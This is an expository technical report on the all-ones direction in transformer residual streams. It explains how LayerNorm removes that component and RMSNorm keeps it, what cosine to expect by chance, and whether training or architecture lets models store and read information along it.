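# The all-ones direction in transformer residual streams and whether models store information along it

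## What the all-ones direction is and what normalisation does to it

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, represents each token of its input (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a list of d numbers. The length d is called the hidden size and is often in the thousands. The all-ones direction is the direction of the vector (1, 1, ..., 1). Moving a vector along this direction raises or lowers every entry by the same amount. How far a vector extends along this direction therefore depends only on the average of its entries, called the per-vector mean.

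Researchers single out this direction because of how normalisation affects it. Transformers normalise their vectors many times between input and output to keep them at a workable scale. LayerNorm, the older of the two common kinds of normalisation, removes the all-ones component each time, while RMSNorm, which most recent language models use, keeps it. The choice between them therefore changes what a model can do if trained models store information along the all-ones direction. Otherwise, removing the component is unnecessary computation.

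### The residual stream and the pre-norm layout

A transformer does not compute a token's vector afresh at every layer. It starts from an embedding, a learned vector for that token, and keeps adding to it. Two kinds of block take turns: attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks), which work on each token's vector separately. Each block produces a vector with d entries and adds it to the running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After l layers it is

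h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + ... + a_l) + (m_1 + ... + m_l),

where h_0 is the embedding, the a's are the outputs of the attention blocks and the m's are the outputs of the MLP blocks. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a block adds stays there until a later block adds the opposite.

The blocks pass information to one another only through the residual stream's d dimensions. Elhage and colleagues put d in the hundreds for small models and up to tens of thousands for large ones; it is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. They expect these dimensions to be in high demand. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLP blocks together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. On that reasoning, there is little reason to expect a model to leave any direction unused,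 including the all-ones direction.

Blocks do not work on the raw stream. In a pre-norm transformer each block first passes a copy of the stream through a normalisation layer:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

In a pre-norm model that uses LayerNorm, each block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. Normalisation removes the all-ones component from this copy, but the stream itself still carries it. The model applies one more normalisation after the last block, just before the output layer turns the vector into predictions.

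The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises the stream itself after each addition: x ← Norm(x + Block(x)). Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that post-norm produces large gradients near the output layer at the start of training, so the learning rate has to start very low and increase gradually. With pre-norm, the gradients are well-behaved and this warm-up can be dropped. Pre-norm is now the standard, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), and *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) says it is usually chosen because it keeps an uninterrupted additive path through the depth of the model.

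Exceptions include Gemma 2, which normalises both before and after each block, and OLMo 2, which normalises after each block instead of before it (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026). Several recent large models also carry a few parallel streams for each token instead of one (*GHC*, 2026). A single normalisation step has the same geometry in all of these models, but its position determines which vectors lose their all-ones component.

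### The per-vector mean is a projection

The four-entry vector x = (4, 1, −1, 2) shows the geometry. Its entries sum to 6, so its per-vector mean μ is 1.5.

The vector (1, 1, ..., 1) has length √d, because its squared entries add up to d. Dividing it by √d gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, which for d = 4 is (½, ½, ½, ½). The component of x along this unit vector is the dot product of the two (multiply matching entries, then add), and it comes to the sum of x's entries divided by √d. Since the sum is d times the mean,

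component along all-ones = dμ / √d = √d × μ.

In the example, that is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The part of x along the direction is 3 times the unit vector, or (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which is the mean repeated in every entry. Centring subtracts the mean from every entry, so it removes exactly the all-ones component and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

To judge whether a component is large, one compares it with the length of the whole vector. That length is √d times the root mean square (RMS) of the entries, so the factors of √d cancel and the cosine of the angle between x and the all-ones direction is simply

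cosine = μ / RMS(x).

The squared entries of the example sum to 22, their average is 5.5, and the RMS is about 2.35. The cosine is 1.5 / 2.35, or about 0.64. Its square is the share, the fraction of the vector's squared length that lies along the direction, which is 9/22, or about 0.41.

The rest of this report uses two identities. First, the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the per-vector mean of the residual stream is the mean of the embedding plus the means of all block outputs so far. A block writes along the all-ones direction exactly when its output has a nonzero mean. Second, the mean square is RMS² = μ² + σ², where μ is the mean of the entries and σ is their standard deviation. In the example, 5.5 = 2.25 + 3.25.

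### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, designed LayerNorm as an alternative to batch normalisation, an earlier method that takes its averages over many training examples and so fits poorly with networks that read sequences of varying length. LayerNorm takes its statistics from one vector at a time:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x's entries, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors with d entries each. Every entry of g starts at 1 and every entry of b starts at 0, and training adjusts them. After training, g and b are the same for every token.

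Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that LayerNorm owed its success to the rescaling and that the centring contributed little. Their RMSNorm leaves the centring out:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x)

In tests on translation, image and question-answering models, RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm, with running times 7% to 64% shorter. The two formulas give the same result when the vector's mean and LayerNorm's bias are both zero. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that have adopted RMSNorm, while classical vision transformers still use LayerNorm.

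LayerNorm's formula looks like ordinary statistics: subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation. Its geometry took longer to get attention. Elhage and colleagues remark in an appendix that the subtraction "just zeros out a single dimension". (They call the subtracted quantity the "average activation", a name that more often refers to the average of many tokens' vectors, which is something else.) Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, then identified the dimension as the all-ones direction and showed that what remains always has length √d. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, put the whole operation, before gain and bias, as a recipe:

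1. Remove the component of x along the all-ones direction.
2. Divide what is left by its length.
3. Multiply by √d.

This agrees with the formula because σ is the length of the centred vector divided by √d. In the example, removing the all-ones component turns (4, 1, −1, 2) into (2.5, −0.5, −2.5, 0.5), which has length √13 ≈ 3.61. Dividing by that length and multiplying by √4 = 2 gives about (1.39, −0.28, −1.39, 0.28).

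RMSNorm rescales x without removing its all-ones component. It divides x = (4, 1, −1, 2) by its length, √22, and multiplies by 2, which gives about (1.71, 0.43, −0.43, 0.85). The result points the same way as x, so its cosine with the all-ones direction is still 0.64.

Now add 10 to every entry of x. That moves the vector 20 units along the all-ones direction and changes nothing else about it.

| Input | Mean | Cosine with all-ones | Share | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
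|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, −1, 2) | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.41 | (1.39, −0.28, −1.39, 0.28) | (1.71, 0.43, −0.43, 0.85) |
| (14, 11, 9, 12) | 11.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | (1.39, −0.28, −1.39, 0.28) | (1.20, 0.94, 0.77, 1.03) |

LayerNorm's output is identical in the two rows. Ba and colleagues had already proved a version of this in terms of weights. If a matrix produces x, adding the same row of numbers to every row of that matrix doesn't change LayerNorm's output, because it only adds a multiple of (1, 1, ..., 1) to x. Zhang and Sennrich point out that RMSNorm lacks this property. In the table, its four outputs are all close to 1 because almost all of the vector now lies along the all-ones direction.

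RMSNorm's output always has length √d before the gain, so a larger mean leaves less of that length for the rest of the vector. Since RMS² = μ² + σ², raising μ increases the number by which RMSNorm divides, and in the example this shrinks the differences between the entries about fivefold. The per-vector mean therefore affects a block behind RMSNorm both directly, as part of its input, and indirectly, through the scale of all the other components. It affects a block behind LayerNorm in neither way, because LayerNorm subtracts μ and divides by σ, which does not depend on μ.

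Software implementations of LayerNorm add a small constant ε, 0.00001 by default, to the variance, so the divisor is √(σ² + ε). *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) includes this constant in its formula. It makes the output very slightly shorter than √d. It also makes a vector lying entirely along the all-ones direction, such as (3, 3, 3, 3), map to zero before the bias is added, whereas the formula without ε would divide zero by zero.

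### Why the gain and bias cannot restore the component

Gupta and colleagues observe that LayerNorm's learned gain and bias cannot restore the component that normalisation removes, because LayerNorm computes a new mean and standard deviation for every vector. Over a training run, that produces far more than 2d statistics, and the gain and bias have only 2d fixed parameters with which to reproduce them. Batch normalisation, by contrast, computes one mean and one standard deviation per dimension, 2d numbers in all, and uses the same ones for every input. A gain and bias can learn to match those numbers and undo the normalisation completely.

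The counting makes the conclusion plausible, and a construction by Brody and colleagues proves it. Any vector v of length 1 at right angles to (1, 1, ..., 1) spans a plane with it. Before gain and bias, LayerNorm sends every vector in this plane to one of just two points, √d times v if the vector's component along v is positive and −√d times v if it is negative. If that component is zero, all entries are equal and the output is undefined.

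The running example x lies in such a plane, as do (14, 11, 9, 12) and (6.5, 0.5, −3.5, 2.5). The last vector has the same mean as x but twice the spread. Normalisation maps all three to (1.39, −0.28, −1.39, 0.28). The gain and bias act only after this step, and no later operation on that output alone can recover which of the three vectors was the input.

LayerNorm's learned gain and bias can still give the output a non-zero mean, but this mean does not depend on the input's mean, so it does not restore the component that was removed. A bias with a non-zero mean adds the same amount along the all-ones direction to every token. An uneven gain produces an amount that varies from token to token, but LayerNorm computes it entirely from the other d − 1 dimensions.

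### The direction 1/g

The gain also changes which direction is missing from LayerNorm's output. Before the gain, the output's entries sum to zero, so it is orthogonal (at right angles) to the all-ones vector. The gain multiplies each entry by a different factor, so this generally no longer holds. Riechers shows that the output minus the bias is instead orthogonal to the vector with entries 1/g₁, 1/g₂, ..., 1/g_d, provided no gain is zero. If z is the vector before the gain, the output minus the bias has entries g_i z_i. Its dot product with the reciprocals is the sum of (1/g_i) g_i z_i, which equals the sum of the z_i and is therefore zero.

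If the gain is (1, 2, 0.5, 1), the example's output becomes about (1.39, −0.55, −0.69, 0.28), and its entries now sum to about 0.4. They sum to zero when weighted by the reciprocals of the gains, (1, 0.5, 2, 1). The cosine between this reciprocal vector and the all-ones vector is 0.9, so even these uneven gains turn the empty direction only moderately away from all-ones. If some gains are zero, the reciprocals do not exist, and the empty directions are the coordinates with zero gain.

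Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, tested this by running nine LayerNorm models on text or images and finding the direction along which the final normalisation layer's output vectors varied least. In the untrained versions of all nine, that direction matched 1/g to four decimal places. This is weak evidence about the gain, because every gain starts at 1, which makes 1/g the all-ones direction. The trained models are a better test. Over eight checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a small language model, the measured direction kept a cosine of at least 0.998 with 1/g, while its cosine with all-ones fell from 1.000 to 0.991.

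In some vision models, 1/g had moved much further from the all-ones direction. The cosine between the two was 0.56 in DINOv2-base, 0.045 in DINOv3-ViT-L and 0.007 in ViT-B/16, where they are almost at right angles. In all three models, the direction of least variation still matched 1/g. Shirodkar and Narayanan also recommend using the result to check measurement code. Because it is a theorem, a mismatch points to an error, such as reading vectors from the wrong place in the model.

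For RMSNorm, by contrast, Shirodkar and Narayanan prove that the gain alone does not determine any direction along which the output is constant for every set of inputs. In their counterexample, the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, and the output also varies along every direction as long as no gain is zero. Apart from the gain, RMSNorm treats all directions alike, including the all-ones direction, so rotating the input rotates the output.

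The place to look for an all-ones component is therefore the residual stream before normalisation. A non-zero mean after LayerNorm and its gain does not show that any of the original component survived. In a model like ViT-B/16, the all-ones direction of the output is far from the direction whose component LayerNorm removed.

Gupta and colleagues argue that centring is justified only if vectors in the residual stream have unusually large components along the all-ones direction, and they conclude from their measurements that centring is redundant. But the size of a component doesn't determine whether it carries information, because a small one can vary with the token and a large one can be the same for every token. The measurements therefore leave open whether a trained model stores anything it uses in this one dimension out of thousands.

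## Working out how large the component would be by chance

Whether an all-ones component is unusually large depends on the hidden size. The running example (4, 1, −1, 2) has a cosine of 0.64 with the all-ones direction, and about a quarter of random four-entry vectors have a cosine at least that far from zero. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine typically has a magnitude of around 0.016, so a cosine of 0.64 would be about 41 times as large.

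"Random" here means that every direction is equally likely. Drawing each of the d entries independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero produces such a vector. The vectors in trained models are not generated this way, but the calculation gives a chance level to compare measurements with.

### Why a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any fixed direction

A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions can be split into components along d perpendicular axes, one of which can be the all-ones direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components add up to 1. Since the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, each squared component has the same average, 1/d.

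The share is the squared cosine, so the squared cosine averages 1/d. The cosine itself averages 0, because a vector and its opposite are equally likely and their cosines cancel. The standard deviation of a quantity with mean 0 is the square root of its average square, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

Coin tosses give the same answer. Suppose we set each of 4,096 entries to +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about √4096 = 64, so the per-vector mean is about 64/4096, or 1/64. The RMS is 1, so the cosine is also about 1/64. A cosine of 0.1 would require a surplus of about 410 heads or tails.

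*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) illustrates this with a globe. If the fixed direction points to the north pole, a random vector most likely lands near the equator. The survey gives 1/√d as the "expected value" of the cosine, but 1/√d is the cosine's typical size. Its average, with signs included, is 0.

### The exact distribution and its tails

The standard deviation alone doesn't rule out occasional large cosines. Ruling them out requires the whole distribution, which *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives in terms of the angle θ between two random vectors. The density of θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), because the unit vectors at angle θ from a fixed direction form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, and its surface area grows as the (d−2)th power of that radius.

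Rewriting this for the cosine t = cos θ costs one factor of sin θ, and the density becomes

density of t ∝ (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2).

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions the exponent is 2,046.5, and the density at t = 0.1 is roughly a billionth of its value at t = 0.

For large d this curve is almost exactly a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d. Cai and colleagues plotted the rescaled density of the angle and found it very close to normal from d = 5 onwards. Near 90°, a small change in the cosine equals the change in the angle in radians, so the angle has a standard deviation of 1/√d radians, or 57.3°/√d. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces the bell-curve limit back to Émile Borel.

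A simple bound covers the tails. The probability that the cosine lies at least ε from zero, on either side, is at most

2 · exp(−dε²/2).

To see why, consider all the directions whose cosine with all-ones is at least ε. The part of the unit ball lying in those directions is a cone with a rounded end. For ε up to about 0.7, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²), centred at distance ε from the origin along the all-ones direction. The smaller ball's volume is (1 − ε²)^(d/2) times the unit ball's, and this factor is at most exp(−dε²/2). Doubling the bound also covers directions whose cosine is −ε or lower. Larger values of ε need a slightly different ball, but the bound still holds. *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry* (Andrews, 2010) reaches a similar bound by slicing the sphere and integrating over the slices.

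With d = 4096 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2 · exp(−20.48), or less than 3 in a billion. The exact probability is lower, between 1 and 2 in ten billion. Among a million random vectors, the chance that at least one has a cosine beyond 0.1 is below 0.3%. This figure comes from adding the bounds for each vector, so it holds whether or not the vectors are independent.

The table gives the chance level for four common hidden sizes. The spread is one standard deviation, so about 95% of random vectors make an angle with the all-ones direction that is within two standard deviations of 90°.

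| Hidden size d | Example model | Typical size of cosine | Spread of angle around 90° | Chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-nano (124M parameters) | 0.036 | 2.07° | 0.130% |
| 1,600 | GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 1.43° | 0.063% |
| 2,048 | Pythia-1.4B | 0.022 | 1.27° | 0.049% |
| 4,096 | Llama-3-8B | 0.016 | 0.90° | 0.024% |

### Near-orthogonality is the default

The derivation doesn't depend on the entries of the all-ones vector, so any other fixed direction gives the same numbers, including one chosen at random. If the all-ones direction has no special role in a model, vectors should therefore be at angles close to 90° to it. Such an angle is not a sign that training has steered vectors away from that direction.

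As a control, Gupta and colleagues measured the angles from hidden vectors to two arbitrarily chosen vectors as well as to the all-ones vector, in models they had trained with LayerNorm and with RMSNorm. The angles to the arbitrary vectors also averaged 90°, with no significant difference from those to all-ones. This weakens the case that the 90° average shows models learning to avoid the all-ones direction, since they can hardly have learned to avoid two arbitrary vectors. If models did avoid the all-ones direction, the cosines would be consistently much closer to zero than the table's spread, across many layers and several models.

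A trained model's vectors cluster in particular regions of the space, so they are not random. The calculation still applies if we hold any one of those vectors fixed and pick the direction at random instead, because the cosine then has exactly the same distribution.

But the swap changes what counts as one draw. Suppose all of a model's vectors pointed roughly the same way. Their cosines with all-ones would all be close to one number, say 0.02, and measuring a million tokens would amount to repeating one draw a million times. The average over those tokens would differ from zero with very high statistical confidence, yet it would still be an ordinary chance result for d = 4096. The right scale for judging such an average is 1/√d, because the standard error over tokens is far too small.

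### Vectors that break the default

The coin-toss argument relies on positive and negative entries cancelling. When the entries share a sign, they don't cancel, and the cosine can be large in any number of dimensions.

The standard example is ReLU, an activation function that MLP blocks apply to each neuron's value separately. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, work out that the outputs have a mean of σ/√(2π) and a mean square of σ²/2. Dividing the mean by the RMS gives the cosine:

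(σ/√(2π)) / (σ/√2) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56.

That is an angle of about 56° and a share of about 32%, and both stay about the same as the vector gains entries. The same calculation gives a cosine of about 0.43 for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that lets small negative values through.

Much weaker asymmetries can also stand out. If the entries have a standard deviation of 1 and every entry shifts up by 0.1, the cosine rises to about 0.1. At d = 4096, that is more than six times its typical size by chance, although the shift would be hard to notice in any single entry.

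A single huge entry has much less effect on the cosine. If one entry has the value A and the rest are negligible, the mean is A/d and the RMS is A/√d, so the cosine is 1/√d, the same as the typical cosine of a random vector. For example, if 4,095 entries have mean 0 and RMS 1, adding one entry of 1,000 raises the mean to 0.24 and the RMS to 15.7, so the cosine is only 0.016. It would take 41 equally large outliers, all with the same sign, to bring the cosine to 0.1.

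Outliers can also hide a real shift. If the 4,095 ordinary entries in this example all move up by 0.1, the cosine is only 0.022, because the outlier accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. Someone measuring only the cosine would miss the shift, so it makes sense to check for outliers before concluding that the entries are balanced.

### Untrained models start at the chance level

The ReLU example doesn't mean that every network with ReLUs has a large all-ones component from the start, because there is normally a matrix between the activation function and the next normalisation layer.

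Francazi and colleagues analyse untrained MLPs with ReLU activations, zero biases and independent random weights centred on zero. Each entry of a linear layer's output is a different random weighted sum of the same inputs. The weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the sums are too, even if all the inputs are positive. As the layer gets wider, the mean of its entries therefore becomes negligible compared with their spread. Subtracting the mean then has almost no effect, so LayerNorm gives nearly the same output as RMSNorm.

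Beyond the first layer, an individual neuron generally has a non-zero average over the dataset. These averages differ from neuron to neuron and are symmetric around zero across the layer. They therefore cancel in the mean that LayerNorm subtracts, which is taken across the layer, but not in the separate mean that batch normalisation subtracts for each neuron.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm are exactly equivalent only in the limit of infinite width. At a width of 4,096, removing a random vector's chance-level component typically shortens the vector by about 0.01%. The equivalence also depends on where the normalisation sits. Directly after a ReLU, the mean is far from zero, so the two give different results.

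The theory covers only plain MLPs, but the argument about random weights holds for any matrix that is independent of its input and has entries centred on zero. In an untrained transformer, every attention and MLP block ends with such a matrix, whose output is added to the residual stream. If the embeddings are also random and centred on zero, the all-ones component should start at about the chance level. Any component well above that level would have to come from training.

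### Negative weight drift

*Bug or Feature²* describes one way in which training can create a non-zero mean. The effect, negative weight drift, concerns pre-activations, the values that a linear layer passes to the activation function. It works as follows:

1. At the start of training, the weights after a given neuron are random, so an active neuron adds a random contribution to the network's output that has nothing to do with the right answer. On average this increases the error, and lowering the neuron's pre-activation would reduce it.
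2. The update to a weight depends on this error signal multiplied by the input to that weight. After a ReLU, the inputs are never negative, so on average gradient descent pushes the weights down.
3. Lower weights multiplied by non-negative inputs give lower pre-activations, and more of them fall below zero.

The drift is fastest in the first training steps, when the error is largest, and the offset then persists. The drift also appears in networks trained on pure noise, which suggests that optimisation causes it rather than the data. The first layer, whose inputs have not passed through an activation function, does not drift. The proof covers only ReLU networks at initialisation, without a normalisation layer that subtracts the mean. The evidence for other activation functions is experimental and has exceptions. In MaxViT-Tiny, a vision model, the weights drifted slightly upwards with GELU.

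In most of the tested set-ups, 60% to 80% of pre-activations were negative, and in GPT-nano 84% to 89% were. If pre-activations roughly follow a bell curve, 70% negative values imply a mean about half a standard deviation below zero. The pre-activation vector would then have a cosine of about −0.46 with the all-ones direction of the MLP's hidden layer, which is much larger in magnitude than expected by chance.

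The paper attributes the absence of drift in a ResNet with batch normalisation to centring. It argues that LayerNorm also suppresses the drift, but its figures give little support for this. In an MLP with ReLU, 70.8% of pre-activations were negative without normalisation and 68.6% with LayerNorm.

None of this shows that the residual stream has a non-zero mean. An MLP's hidden layer is wider than the stream, so its all-ones direction lies in a different space. The down-projection matrix maps hidden activations into the stream, and a neuron whose outgoing weights average to zero adds nothing to the stream's per-vector mean, however strongly it activates.

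The down-projection might itself drift. The paper argues that it meets the condition for drift because its inputs are one-sided. Averaged over 23 GPT-nano runs, they ranged from about 0 to 39, while the inputs to the MLP's first matrix ranged from −6.65 to 7.47. But drift also requires a consistent error signal on a matrix's outputs, and the theorem proves this only for outputs that go on to a ReLU. The down-projection's outputs go into the residual stream, where entries can have either sign.

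If such a drift did occur, even a very small one would matter. Consider an MLP with 3,072 neurons, four times a hidden size of 768, whose activations have a cosine of 0.56 with the all-ones direction of the neuron space, as ReLU gives. Lowering every weight in the down-projection by 1% of the weights' standard deviation would lower all 768 outputs by the same amount. Because the activations are all non-negative, the small changes add up, and the drop is 0.01 × √3072 × 0.56, or about 0.31, relative to the spread of the outputs. The block's output would then have a cosine of about −0.30 with the all-ones direction of the residual stream, more than eight times the typical chance value of 0.036 in magnitude. *Bug or Feature²* does not measure the stream's per-vector mean, so its results don't show whether this happens in practice.

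## Checking whether any part of the model can read the direction

A component of the residual stream affects a model's output only if some later part of the model reads it. The architecture largely determines whether any part can read the all-ones component, so this is worth checking before measuring anything. Checking means listing every place where the model reads the residual stream and seeing whether centring comes first.

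In a standard pre-norm transformer, three kinds of component read the residual stream. Each attention block reads it through its query, key and value matrices. Each MLP block reads it through its first matrix, or through two parallel matrices in the gated MLPs of many recent models. The output layer reads it at the end. Each of these comes after a normalisation layer, so whether it can read the all-ones direction depends on the type of normalisation.

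### Pre-norm models with LayerNorm

If every part of the model that reads the residual stream reads it through a LayerNorm, the all-ones component cannot affect the output. To prove this, we add c**1** to one token's stream at some layer, where **1** is the vector (1, 1, ..., 1).

1. The addition raises the mean of the entries by c and leaves their standard deviation alone. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so LayerNorm(x + c**1**) = LayerNorm(x).
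2. The next block therefore receives the same input as before and produces the same output.
3. Adding that output to the stream gives x + c**1** + Block(x), which is the old result plus the same c**1**.
4. The same happens at every later block, and the final LayerNorm removes c**1** before the output layer.

An attention block also reads the streams of other tokens, but each of those passes through LayerNorm too, so c can differ between tokens and between layers without changing the output. The constant ε makes no difference, because the shift does not change the variance. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this invariance to convert LayerNorm models into equivalent RMSNorm models.

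So the model can't use numbers stored along this direction. If c were each token's position in the text, for example, anyone with access to the stream could read the position from each vector's mean, but the model's predictions would be the same as with c = 0. GPT-2 XL's offset along this direction likewise has no effect on what the rest of that model computes.

TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, relies on the same conclusion. Its documentation states that a model that applies LayerNorm before every read from the residual stream never uses the all-ones direction, so it effectively has one fewer dimension.

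*Flat oceans* (2026) counts the independent weight changes that LayerNorm cancels, one for each column of a writing matrix and one for its bias. An MLP with 3,072 neurons therefore has 3,073 independent ways to change the down-projection and its bias without any effect. Reading matrices have a matching freedom along the direction 1/g. Large weights along 1/g only add a constant, which an adjustment to the matrix's bias can cancel, so they are not evidence that a block reads anything.

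The proof assumes exact arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. If the stream were stored in that format, adding 300 to every entry would round away most of the detail in entries of ordinary size. An enormous component along the direction could therefore destroy other information in the stream, but it would still not be a usable way to store information.

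### What training does to a component that nothing reads

The invariance also constrains training. If adding c**1** to the stream never changes the loss, the loss has zero slope in that direction. This slope is the sum of the entries of the loss gradient with respect to the stream, so those entries always sum to zero.

Each column of a writing matrix, such as an MLP's down-projection, holds the d weights through which one neuron writes to the stream. The column's sum determines how much that neuron writes along the all-ones direction. The gradient of a column is the neuron's activation times the gradient at the stream, summed over tokens. Because the entries of the stream gradient sum to zero, the entries of the column's gradient do too, so a step of plain gradient descent does not change the column's sum.

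This is an instance of a general theorem. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) considers groups of parameters where adding the same constant to each one leaves the loss unchanged. It proves that gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, conserves the sum of those parameters, and that weight decay (a small shrinkage of all weights at every step) makes the sum decay exponentially. The paper tests this on VGG-16, an image classifier whose output softmax creates the same symmetry in the last layer. The column sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. The paper does not test LayerNorm, so applying the theorem to writing matrices is a short derivation rather than a tested result.

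Weight decay can shrink the column sums slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step shrinks them by 0.003%, so about 5% of their initial value remains after 100,000 steps. Even when the column sums are fixed, the component along the all-ones direction can change during training, because a block's mean output is the sum of its neurons' activations weighted by the column sums, and the activations change.

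By this argument, plain gradient descent cannot cause negative weight drift in a pre-norm LayerNorm model by lowering all the weights of a down-projection together, because that change does not affect the loss. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, is an exception. Jiang and colleagues note that dropout at the end of a block breaks the zero mean of the block's output. A shift that is equal in all entries before dropout is uneven afterwards, so it affects the loss, and the column sums can move.

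#### Adam can move the sums

Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. Gradient entries that sum to zero before this rescaling may not sum to zero afterwards.

If a column has four entries and its gradient is (3, −1, −1, −1), plain gradient descent lowers the first weight by three units and raises the others by one each, so the sum does not change. Adam's first step instead moves every weight by the full learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first weight falls by 0.001 and the others rise by 0.001 each, so the sum rises by 0.002. The loss does not reverse this, so only weight decay shrinks the sum back toward zero.

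Such changes accumulate only if the gradients are consistently lopsided. Otherwise, the sum wanders at random. The closest evidence is in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025), which studies a different sum that gradient descent conserves. At the output layer, the gradients of all the tokens' embeddings add up to zero, so gradient descent, with or without momentum, keeps the average embedding fixed. Adam does not, because it rescales each token's gradient by an amount that depends on how common the token is. In models with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the average embedding grew to 82% of the typical embedding's length, compared with only 3% when the rescaling was the same for all tokens.

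Adam can therefore turn a sum that should stay fixed into one of the largest features of a weight matrix. That sum runs over tokens, whereas the all-ones component is a sum over dimensions. Token frequencies differ by orders of magnitude and stay the same throughout training, so Adam's rescaling is uneven across tokens in a very consistent way. It is less clear that the d weights of one neuron differ as consistently. The remedy equalises the rescaling across tokens but not across dimensions, so it would not carry over.

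#### Tied embeddings

Many models use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. As an input, an embedding goes into the stream, and its gradient sums to zero like that of any other writing weight. In its output role it gets a second gradient. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk give this for token i as

gradient = (p_i − δ_i) h,

where h is the final hidden vector, p_i is the predicted probability of token i, and δ_i is 1 if i is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. The part of this gradient along the all-ones direction is proportional to the mean of h. That mean is generally not zero, because h has already passed through the final LayerNorm's gain and bias.

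The rest is a derivation. The score of token i includes the term d × (mean of h) × (mean of i's embedding). If the mean of h is about the same for every token, this term raises or lowers token i's score by a fixed amount, and the model could learn to use it to make common tokens more likely. With d = 768, a mean of 0.05 in h and 0.02 in the embedding would add 0.77 to the score, enough to roughly double a rare token's probability.

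The same embedding then enters the stream whenever token i appears in the input. The per-vector mean would carry information about how common the token is. A researcher could decode that information from the stream, even though no block can read it.

### Two routes under RMSNorm

Behind RMSNorm, the per-vector mean affects a block both directly and through the scale of the other components. To see how, take one neuron in the next MLP, with reading weights w_i, and split each entry of the stream into the mean μ and a remainder z_i. Apart from any bias, the neuron's input is

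(μ × Σ g_i w_i + Σ g_i w_i z_i) / √(μ² + σ²).

The direct effect is the mean times the sum over dimensions of gain times weight, so it is zero if that sum is zero. The denominator shrinks the rest of the input by the same factor regardless of the neuron's weights.

Two neurons show the difference. All gains equal 1, the stream is the running example (4, 1, −1, 2), and the shifted stream is the same vector with 10 added to every entry.

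| Reading weights | Sum of weights | RMSNorm, original | RMSNorm, shifted | LayerNorm, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.28 | 1.98 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0 | 2.13 | 0.43 | 2.77 |

For these two vectors, the neuron with weights (1, 0, 1, 0) responds only to the mean, so its input is zero after a LayerNorm. The weights (1, 0, −1, 0) cancel the mean, but under RMSNorm the shift still increases the denominator, which cuts that neuron's input to a fifth.

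The denominator matters only when the component is large, because it scales the other components by √(1 − share). A share of 1% shrinks them by 0.5%, and a share of 50% shrinks them by 29%. A small component can still matter through the direct route if the reading weights along it are large, as with any other direction.

Since the loss now depends on the component, the loss gradient generally has an all-ones part. Training can therefore shape the component, and gradient descent no longer conserves the column sums.

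Some models do use the normalisation denominator, though not necessarily along all-ones. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024) studied neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but hardly affect the scores of individual tokens directly. These neurons write to directions that the output layer barely reads. This makes the final vector longer, so the final normalisation scales down everything else. The scores move closer together, and the model becomes less confident, while its top choice usually stays the same.

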